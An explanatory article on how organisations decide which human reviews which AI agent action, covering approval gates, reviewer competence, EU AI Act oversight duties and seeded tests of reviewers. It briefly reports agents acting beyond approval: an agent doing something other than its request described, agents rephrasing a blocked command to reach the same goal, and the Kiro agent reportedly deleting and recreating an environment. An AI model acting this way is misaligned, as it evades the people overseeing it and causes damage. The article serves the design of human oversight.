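# Deciding Which Human Should Review Which AI Agent Action

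## What it means for a person to review an AI agent's action

Human review of AI agents is a safety practice in which a person checks a step that an AI system proposes, and allows or blocks it. Organisations use it for steps that could do damage, such as deleting files, sending messages or moving money. But agents propose far more steps than people can read, and someone who can judge a payment may not know whether a database command is safe. Organisations therefore have to decide which steps a person should review, and which person should review them. Researchers developed many of the methods for deciding this before today's agents existed, for classification tasks such as fraud detection and reading medical images, in which a program labels cases and hands some of them to people.

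### Agents and approval gates

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal that a user gives it. Its core is a large language model, which reads instructions and produces text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists memory, planning and tools among the other parts. Tools matter most here. A tool is a function that the model can call to do something beyond writing text, such as reading a file, running a command or making a payment. An agent that can only read one folder will do little harm whatever it plans, while the same model with a company's cloud credentials could do a great deal. An agent action is a step that an agent proposes to take using a tool.

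An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person or a program allows or blocks it. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) treat the human version as a basic component of software built around agents. They describe it as a checkpoint where execution pauses for someone's permission, clarification or other input.

Most gates send only a minority of actions to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design. The gate first applies rules that forbid actions, which override everything else, and then rules that let low-risk actions through. A person reviews any action that neither set of rules covers. The rules depend on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

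IMDA describes such settings in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. The agent can read files without approval, and permission to edit files lasts for one session. Permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can be permanent for a project, so one approval may cover later commands that the reviewer never sees. The software can ask again if a later command looks suspicious.

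A program can also approve or block actions in the person's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that screens the coding agent's actions. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

A reviewer asked to approve an action usually sees a short request: a command, a file name, perhaps a sentence of explanation. IMDA advises keeping requests brief and making the risk plain, since few people can decipher long logs. That seems right, but it means the reviewer judges a summary, and if the agent wrote the summary, the reviewer depends on the system under review to describe the action accurately. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners, one of whom had approved an action expecting one thing, only for the agent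 to do another.

The verdict is the reviewer's decision to allow or block the action. Some gates also let the reviewer edit the proposal, which amounts to blocking one action and proposing another. A block can leave it unclear whether the reviewer is rejecting only the command or the whole approach, and an agent that assumes the former can then propose a different command to achieve the same goal. If no reviewer is reachable, IMDA advises blocking by default.

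### Whether, who and how many

The phrase "human in the loop" combines three separate decisions: whether an action needs human review, which person should review it, and how many people should. Coding tools tend to make the second decision by default, sending the review request to whoever is using the agent.

Suppose an agent working for a web designer proposes to change a firewall rule. The gate may correctly hold the change for human review but send it to someone who cannot tell a safe rule from a dangerous one. If that reviewer is the web designer, adding a second web designer would probably help little, since both would tend to miss the same things. One network engineer would help more than either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as work that an organisation can divide among several roles: an operator watches single outputs, a subject specialist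 takes borderline cases, and developers follow the system's behaviour over time.

### Before, during and after

Reviewing an action before the agent takes it can prevent harm. During a run, a person can monitor the agent and stop it, but this helps only if they notice the problem in time. An audit afterwards can lead to repairs and better rules, but it cannot reverse some actions, such as sending an email.

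Timing also changes what an organisation can measure. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, models a setting in which the agent finishes its work and a score then determines whether the result goes to a person. Let *q* be the share of results that people review, *s* the success rate among results accepted automatically, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that people resolve correctly. Then

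reliability = (1 − *q*)*s* + *qh*.

With *q* = 20%, *s* = 95% and *h* = 80%, reliability is 92%. Perfect reviewers would raise it to 96%. Reliability therefore depends both on picking out the doubtful cases and on how well people review them.

When a person reviews a run after the agent has finished, the organisation can try many cut-off scores on the same recorded runs. This works less well for an approval gate in the middle of a run, because a block changes what the agent does next, and old records cannot fully show what would have happened under a different rule. For the same reason, methods from medical imaging, where a scan stays the same whoever reads it, apply less well to approval gates.

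### Misses, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

A reviewer can make two kinds of error, a miss (allowing a dangerous action) and a false alarm (blocking a safe one). Sensitivity is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer blocks, and specificity is the share of safe actions the reviewer allows. The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous.

If 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, a base rate of 1%, a reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity blocks 9 of the dangerous actions and about 50 (5%) of the 990 safe ones. A person who approves everything without looking blocks no actions, safe or dangerous.

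| | Dangerous actions blocked | Misses | False alarms | Right verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful reviewer | 9 | 1 | about 50 | about 95% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99% |

By overall accuracy, the person who never looks is better by four percentage points. Accuracy is the wrong measure of a reviewer, because at a low base rate nearly all of it comes from safe actions. (The 90% is also generous: in a test by Anthropic, paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands.)

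Approval rates have a similar weakness. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But a flawless reviewer in this example would also approve 99% of actions, so someone has to know which actions were dangerous to tell that reviewer from one who approves everything.

The base rate also affects how likely a blocked action is to be dangerous. Of the roughly 59 actions that the careful reviewer blocks, only 9 are dangerous. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were dangerous, the same reviewer would block 90 of them and about 45 safe ones, so most blocks would be correct. The difference comes entirely from the mix of actions, which depends on what the gate sends to people.

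The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. The careful reviewer prevents 9 misses but causes about 50 false alarms. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the review is worthwhile if a miss does more than about five and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio is surely far higher for a command that could wipe a customer database, though it may well be lower for one that overwrites a scratch file.

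The same reasoning gives a rule for when to block. Let *p* be the probability, after the reviewer has looked, that the action is dangerous. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Allowing the action costs *pM* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a harmful action is 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm, a reviewer should block any action whose probability of being harmful is above 1/101, just under 1%.

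A reviewer who blocks more is not necessarily more skilled. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach oversight through signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their readiness to raise the alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how people work with AI, gives the standard formula for the ability:

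*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*).

Here *H* is the sensitivity, *FA* is the share of safe cases falsely flagged, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The careful reviewer has a *d′* of about 2.9. If that reviewer became more suspicious without getting better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, then on the theory's usual assumptions sensitivity could rise to 97.5%, but specificity would fall to about 83% and false alarms would rise from about 50 to about 165. The reviewer would still score higher on a test that counts only the dangerous actions caught.

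### How developers review agents now

There is still little research on how people oversee agents in real work, and much of it concerns programmers. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents in their jobs at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

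These developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, such as listing things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it, and split large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched an agent while it ran. They talked about reviewing the finished work more than any other form of oversight, and one developer read and approved every line.

Others took shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, relied on passing tests instead of reading the code, or skimmed the output for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when it used a library or language they did not know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had been unfamiliar with a month earlier, after looking over every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

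That last habit is the most relevant to deciding who should review what, because the developers deferred to the agent where they were least able to catch its mistakes. Records of approvals don't show whether the reviewer knew enough to judge the action. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common the habit is. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw so little need to watch the agents as they worked.

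A larger and more recent survey separates reviewing an agent's code from approving its actions, which the interviews mostly treat together. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

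Awareness of the risks was not associated with closer review. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect much from warnings alone, though it does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Half of the respondents required extra human review for high-risk changes, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

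In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These answers are self-reported, so reviewers are probably less careful than the figures indicate. The answers suggest that reviewers already pay more attention to riskier requests, each using their own rule that nobody else has checked.

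### The assignment problem

Reviewers cannot realistically read everything carefully. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Contributors from 13 countries to a scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 also concluded that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of them. They favour human decisions at set points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

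Organisations then have to budget reviewers' time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. When requests exceed that load, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

What remains is a problem of matching. Actions arrive with different stakes and different subject matter. Each reviewer has a capacity, the number of reviews that person can do in a period without a set loss of quality. Each also has a competence, the probability of giving the right verdict on a given kind of action, and since overall accuracy misleads, the router needs it separately for dangerous actions and for safe ones. The router is the rule or model that decides who, if anyone, reviews an action. If an action is dangerous with probability *p*, giving it to a reviewer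 with sensitivity *a* and specificity *b* for that kind of action has an expected cost of

*p*(1 − *a*)*M* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*F*,

plus the reviewer's time. The router's task is to keep the total low across all actions without pushing anyone past capacity, and it may use an automated check, one person or several.

The organisation can set *M* and *F* by judgement, but the router has to use estimates of the other quantities. Sensitivity is especially hard to estimate because a person who reviews 1,000 actions at a base rate of 1% sees only about ten dangerous ones.

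## What makes a reviewer qualified for a given action

A reviewer's competence depends on the kind of action, so the router needs a separate estimate for each combination of reviewer and kind of action. Older research on skilled judgment supports this. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) reviews studies of chess masters, radiologists and auditors, and ties their accuracy to the field each practised in.

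### Why overall accuracy picks the wrong person

Suppose that 95% of an agent's actions are routine and 5% touch a database. A manager gives the right verdict on 96% of the routine actions but only 50% of the database actions. A database engineer is right on 90% of both. Over 1,000 actions, the right verdicts come out like this:

| | Routine (950) | Database (50) | All 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
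| Manager reviews everything | 912 | 25 | 937 (93.7%) |
| Database engineer reviews everything | 855 | 45 | 900 (90%) |
| Each kind goes to the better reviewer | 912 | 45 | 957 (95.7%) |

A router that ranks people by overall accuracy would send everything to the manager, who gets half of the database actions wrong.

The manager's lead depends on the mix of work and on counting every error equally. If database actions made up more than about 13% of the work, the engineer would have the higher overall score, though neither person's skill would have changed. Once a wrong verdict on a database action does about three times as much harm as one on a routine action, the engineer is the better choice even if one person reviews everything.

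A reviewer also has to do better than a rule that allows or blocks every action of a given kind. Let *X* be the average loss from allowing them all, and *Y* the average loss from blocking them all (*pM* and (1 − *p*)*F* in the earlier notation). The average loss with a reviewer of sensitivity *a* and specificity *b* is (1 − *a*)*X* + (1 − *b*)*Y*.

If the manager is in effect tossing a coin over database actions, *a* and *b* are both one half and the cost lies midway between *X* and *Y*. The organisation would do at least as well to block all database actions or allow them all, whichever has the lower cost, and save the manager's time. The same is true of any reviewer whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 or less.

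A reviewer also needs to be more accurate when the stakes are higher. If the engineer is right about 90% of dangerous database actions and 90% of safe ones, the engineer beats both blanket rules only while neither *X* nor *Y* is more than nine times the other. If 1% of actions are dangerous and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, *X* and *Y* are nearly equal, and the engineer does much better than either rule. If a miss does 2,000 times as much harm, *X* is about 20 times *Y*, and blocking everything does less harm than relying on the engineer alone. So the same person could be qualified to judge changes to a test database but not to decide alone on deleting the only copy of the customer records.

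It is still unclear how finely to divide actions into kinds. "Database actions" includes both reading a table and deleting one, and an engineer may be much better at judging reads than deletions. Narrower kinds make each estimate of a reviewer's ability more relevant but leave fewer past cases to base it on. It probably makes sense to divide actions more by the knowledge needed to judge them than by the tool the agent uses.

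### Rank, authority and other stand-ins

Few organisations have figures on reviewers' competence, so they rely on qualities that are easier to see. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a column from a customer database. A senior manager has rank and long experience, though perhaps only in sales. A certified database administrator has a credential, which shows that they once passed an exam. The product owner has the authority to make a binding decision to allow or block the deletion. The developer who started the agent knows the project and is available, since the request has appeared on their screen. The head of the department is accountable if the deletion goes wrong. Yet none of these people might know whether another program still reads the column.

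Familiarity with the project is probably the closest thing to competence here, because the missing fact is specific to the project and no exam covers it. But the developer may know the project well and still not know how deleting a column affects the programs that depend on it.

A reviewer must have authority and be available before competence matters, because someone else can overrule a reviewer who lacks authority, and a reviewer who is asleep gives no verdict. A router can therefore list the people who are authorised to decide and reachable in time, then choose the most competent of them for that kind of action. Sometimes nobody on the list can judge the action, so choosing the best of them does not help. If the most competent person overall lacks authority, the organisation can grant it for that kind of action or have that person advise whoever decides. Holding reviewers accountable may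 well make them more careful, but it does not give them knowledge they lack.

Job titles are also only a rough guide to expertise. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave the same data-science task to 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. They measured expertise with a questionnaire in which participants rated themselves on seven skills the task needed. Three of the eight people who counted as experts were not data scientists, and two product managers scored higher than four of the five data scientists. Self-ratings may partly reflect confidence, but a router that chose reviewers by job title would have excluded both product managers.

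### What EU law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats competence and authority as separate requirements. Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give those people the support they need. High-risk systems include ones used in hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The requirement would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not a coding agent at an online shop.

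Article 14 deals with how developers build these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 14(5) adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it counts as disproportionate under EU or national law, which could exempt much of the use that people worry about most.

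These duties do not apply yet. They were postponed by the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that this group includes biometrics, so the two-person rule is postponed too. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

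The Act does not define competence or authority. It does define "AI literacy", roughly as the knowledge someone needs to use AI systems in an informed way, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. Under the amended Article 4, organisations must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, reads "competence" in Article 26(2) as a reference to Article 4. If that is right, a person who understands AI systems well could count as competent to oversee a credit-scoring system while knowing little about credit. The word "necessary" in Article 26(2) seems to support a broader reading, in which competence must fit the decisions at hand, but the Act does not specify how much is necessary or for what. Article 26(3) leaves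 organisations free to arrange their own staff and resources.

According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often assume that an organisational chart satisfies Article 26(2). A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person can tell a bad output from a good one.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways regulators could check compliance. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has had adequate training, has been told about over-reliance on AI and has a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they notice wrong outputs and correctly override them. The checklist is cheap, but the manager and the database engineer in the example above could both pass it. The empirical test would tell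 them apart if it included enough database actions, but it takes specialist staff, may not carry over from one setting to another, and raises the question of how often to repeat it. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and testing people where the result is unclear. This seems sensible, though a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. Standards bodies were still working on those standards when the paper was written, and Orrick names the difficulty of producing technical standards as one cause of the postponement.

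### Should senior people sign off?

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had introduced a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's summary, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The report followed a series of outages and cited an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes.

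Rogelberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *Proceed with caution* that Amazon denied any such requirement existed, and in a public statement Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. The company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a vaguer measure that CNBC found in internal documents, in which a senior vice president wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site. So it is unclear what, if anything, Amazon changed. The reported rule is still worth judging on its merits because it is an obvious one for a company to adopt.

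Having senior engineers review agents' actions has several advantages. Everyone already knows who they are, so a company can start immediately without assessing anyone's skills. Senior engineers tend to have seen more systems fail, and they usually have the authority to stop a release. GeekWire recounts a Financial Times story about a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, in which the coding agent Kiro, which engineers had allowed to make changes, chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputed that its AI tools were to blame. Still, someone who has been through a few outages is probably more likely to question a proposal like that. The delay for review may also help if engineers take more care over a change that they have to defend to a colleague.

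Seniority is a single ranking, so it doesn't capture how an engineer's competence varies by area. A senior engineer who has spent ten years on the shopping app may be worse at judging a database change than a mid-level engineer who runs the database. The reported rule would send the change to the senior engineer anyway. It would also exempt senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes from the new requirement, even in areas they don't know. Because the rule covers every AI-assisted change by a less senior engineer, the same few people would have to review trivial changes along with important ones. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the months before, by Roytburg's count, which may have made experienced reviewers harder to find.

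In the one AI-related incident that Amazon acknowledged, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A sign-off rule for code might not have applied, depending on what the engineer did with the advice. If it had, the reviewer would have needed to know that the wiki page was out of date. The person most likely to know that is someone who works on the system, whatever their rank.

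Seniority is a reasonable default for a company that knows nothing else about its reviewers. It works better within an area, so that a database change goes to a senior database engineer. Once the company has evidence about who judges which actions well, it should use that evidence instead.

### Does experience predict good judgment?

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) compared 140 radiologists' error, on a 100-point scale, when they read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. Some radiologists improved with the predictions and others got worse. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would improve. When Yu and colleagues used all three to split the radiologists into two groups, the group expected to gain more reduced its error by 0.07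 points and the other group by 0.09. When they split the radiologists by their measured results instead, one half's error fell by 0.47 points and the other half's rose by 0.36.

The study measured how much AI help changed a radiologist's accuracy, not the radiologist's final accuracy. An excellent radiologist may gain nothing because there is little left to gain, so the results don't show that experience is useless for choosing a reviewer. People with the same job can also differ greatly. Without AI, the radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 20% to almost 93%.

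Yu and colleagues also demonstrated a mistake that any organisation could make when comparing its reviewers. When they measured radiologists' unaided skill and their gain from AI on the same X-rays, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit more. When they used separate X-rays for each measurement, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. A radiologist who does badly on a case partly through bad luck will tend to do better on it the next time, whether or not the AI helps.

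Two studies from October 2026 come closer to the review of agent actions, because participants had to find errors in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a usable result. The rate rose with self-rated Python skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

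This is the most direct evidence so far that skill in the subject matter helps a person catch an agent's errors, but it is limited because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Even the advanced programmers left more than four in ten defects unfixed. The task mattered at least as much as the person. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, although every task called for a single Python function. If a company recorded one competence figure for "Python changes", it would be averaging over that whole range.

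Familiarity with AI tools did not predict the outcome in either the X-ray study or the coding study. The two studies measured different outcomes, so this is only suggestive evidence against treating AI literacy as the competence an overseer needs.

In a study by Ma and colleagues, professionals had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, with an agent's help. The data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent would invent that information from the same variables it then used for the prediction, which made the model's high accuracy meaningless. Among the fifteen people who produced a working model, four of the six experts (67%) and seven of the nine novices (78%) failed to notice the circularity. With groups this small, the gap is not evidence of a difference between experts and novices. The only two participants who spotted or avoided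 the problem were data scientists.

Expertise seems to have helped only people who used it. On questions testing how well they understood their finished work, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts, who had left most of the work to the agent, scored zero. One of them handed everything to three subagents and ran out of time before looking at the result. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Both experiments also asked people to produce or repair work over many minutes, while a reviewer at an approval gate usually reads a short request and allows or blocks it, so the catch rates may not carry over.

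If a company relies on reviewers to decline whatever they feel unable to judge, those who most need to decline will probably do so least often. Both studies suggest this. When participants in the coding study left a hidden defect unfixed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Ma and colleagues compared people's descriptions of their involvement when working with AI with their actual involvement during the task. Seven of the 12 novices had overstated their involvement and none had understated it, while experts were more likely to understate theirs.

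## Testing reviewers with cases whose answers are known

Reviewers are unreliable judges of their own competence, so an organisation has to measure that competence to know which actions each reviewer can judge. The most direct way is a seeded test, a case with a known answer placed among a reviewer's real work. If the organisation knows that a request is dangerous, it only has to record whether the reviewer blocks it.

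### How a seeded test works

To write a test case, someone who knows the system starts with a real request and changes one detail to make it dangerous, for example by pointing a delete command at the live customer database instead of a test copy. A second specialist should judge the case independently, because an error in the answer key would cause correct verdicts to be marked wrong. The test set also needs safe requests that look alarming, since otherwise a reviewer who blocked everything would get a perfect score.

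The software then shows the test case in the same format as any other request, but the reviewer may still recognize it from its content. A developer who has asked an agent to fix a web page will be surprised by a request to change payroll records, and may guess that it is a test. The most convincing cases are probably altered versions of actions the agent was already about to take.

A seeded action must never run, so the software that displays it should have no connection to the tool that would carry it out. The software must also hide the verdict from the agent, which might otherwise change its plan in response to a block. Once the reviewer answers, the software reveals that the action was a test and shows the agent's real request, which still needs a verdict. Revealing the test promptly also stops the reviewer from reporting an incident that never happened.

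The organisation records the results in a confusion matrix, a table showing how often a reviewer gives each possible verdict for each true answer. It needs a separate matrix for each reviewer and kind of action, so a reviewer who blocks 18 of 20 dangerous database requests has an estimated sensitivity of 90% for database requests only.

### The precedent in airport screening

Airports have long tested their X-ray screeners this way. Threat image projection inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that the threat was fictional. The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of these images the screener detects. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

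The method depends on the images looking real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into a bag.

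Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose, since two thirds of the images looked realistic. That seems fair for keeping screeners alert, but less so for measuring their performance. The average hit rate at the airport was 88%, but if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. Among images of bags, flaws were also more common when the threat was easy to see, so a good score may come partly from images that were both easy and obviously fake.

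Tests of agent actions would avoid some of these flaws, because software can make a fake text request look exactly like a real one. Unrealistic scenarios are the greater risk. A command to delete every file on a server is the text equivalent of the gun on the purse, and a reviewer who blocks it may still miss a subtle change to access permissions.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a reviewer's true sensitivity for some kind of action is *s*, and the organisation wants to estimate it to within a margin *e* with 95% confidence. The usual approximation for the number of dangerous test cases is

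*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *e*².

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is about 140. Testing 20 reviewers on 5 kinds of action therefore takes about 14,000 dangerous cases, or 700 per reviewer. At two a day, each reviewer needs 350 working days to finish, and by then both the reviewers and the agents will have changed.

A perfect record is also limited evidence that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who misses 5% of dangerous actions still has about a 4.6% chance of blocking 60 in a row. So 60 tests without a miss are only just enough to rule out a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence, and not enough to rule out 4%. Ruling out a 1% miss rate takes about 300 tests without a miss. Reviewers of the most damaging actions need the most testing, because they have to be the most reliable.

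Choosing between two people takes far fewer cases than measuring either of them precisely. If one reviewer's sensitivity is 90% and another's is 60%, 20 tests each will put the better one ahead about 98% of the time. If the second reviewer's sensitivity is 80%, the figure drops to about 75%, though a wrong choice also does less harm. A small set of tests can therefore identify people who are clearly unqualified to review a kind of action, even if it can't rank the good reviewers.

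### Pooling results across reviewers

An organisation can get more out of a few tests by using everyone's results to interpret each person's. The beta-binomial model does this for one kind of action. It treats each reviewer's sensitivity as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. The average sensitivity is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and a larger sum *α* + *β* means that the reviewers are more alike. The organisation estimates both parameters from the whole group's results. For a reviewer who blocks *x* of *n* dangerous test cases, the estimated sensitivity is then

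(*α* + *x*) / (*α* + *β* + *n*).

If *α* = 18 and *β* = 2, the group's average is 90%. A reviewer who blocks 10 out of 10 gets an estimate of 93%, not 100%, and one who blocks 5 out of 10 gets 77%, not 50%. In effect, the model adds 20 test results with the group's average score to each reviewer's record. This changes the estimate a lot for a reviewer with 10 real tests, but hardly at all for one with 140.

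Pooling saves more tests when reviewers differ less. With these parameters, an estimate of 90% with a margin of 5 points still takes almost 120 tests per reviewer and kind of action, or about 12,000 in total. If *α* + *β* were 100, about 40 would be enough, and the total would fall to 4,000. But most reviewers would then be within a few points of one another, so choosing among them would help little.

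The model also assumes that, before testing, the organisation has no reason to expect one reviewer to be better than another. That is wrong for a group of network engineers and one web designer. If the designer blocks 5 of 10 dangerous firewall changes, pooling raises the designer's estimated block rate from 50% to 77% because of the engineers' results. The organisation should pool the two professions separately, or include profession in the model.

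A larger hierarchical model, which estimates individuals and groups together, can also pool results across kinds of action, for example by using a reviewer's results on payments to help estimate their skill with databases. This works only to the extent that the two skills are correlated. It can fail for someone like the manager who was excellent on routine actions but guessed on database ones.

Both models need to account for how hard each case is. Some defects in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues were far harder to catch than others, and a reviewer who got the harder cases by chance would look incompetent. Riz à Porta and colleagues measured the difficulty of each fictional threat by how often the airport's screeners missed it over a year. A company with 20 reviewers has much less data, and might do better to give everyone the same cases.

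### The low-prevalence effect

Seeded tests make dangerous actions more common among the actions reviewers see, which can affect how well reviewers spot them. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search images somewhat like those that baggage screeners see, and told them after each answer whether they were right. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect.

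The first major dispute was over whether people failed to see the rare targets or answered too fast. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 people look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of images contained a target, people without the key missed 31% of the targets, and people with it missed 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many of the misses happened because people had got used to pressing "absent" and pressed it by mistake. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people frequently miss some types of rare target even when they can correct themselves.

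For an approval gate, the experiment at least suggests holding an approved action for a few seconds so that the reviewer can take the approval back. But its result can't explain all the misses in slower, more expert work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped a set of breast X-rays into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare, and also showed the same X-rays in a session where cancer was common. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the special session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a HealthManagement news report. A company that tests its reviewers in one afternoon with a stack of mostly dangerous requests will therefore probably get scores that are too high.

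*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete review of the evidence, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. This shift was larger in smaller studies, which may be a sign of publication bias. Some shift is reasonable, since the same suspicious detail is less likely to indicate danger when danger is rarer. It becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm and the reviewer's threshold doesn't reflect that.

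Boredom may be part of the reason people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) regularly asked 60 people during a search task whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of their analyses.

The effect may not carry over to agent actions. Reading one command and deciding whether it is safe is closer to classification than to searching a cluttered image. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments that found the opposite effect. When one category became rarer and people got no feedback, they stretched it to include more cases. Reviewers at an approval gate seldom learn whether they were right, so they could conceivably become more suspicious as dangerous actions get rarer. Nobody seems to have tested this with agent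 actions.

### How seeding changes what it measures

If 10 of the 1,000 actions a reviewer checks are dangerous and the organisation adds 20 dangerous tests, the share of dangerous actions rises from 1% to almost 3%. To keep the share at 1%, the organisation would also have to add 1,980 safe tests.

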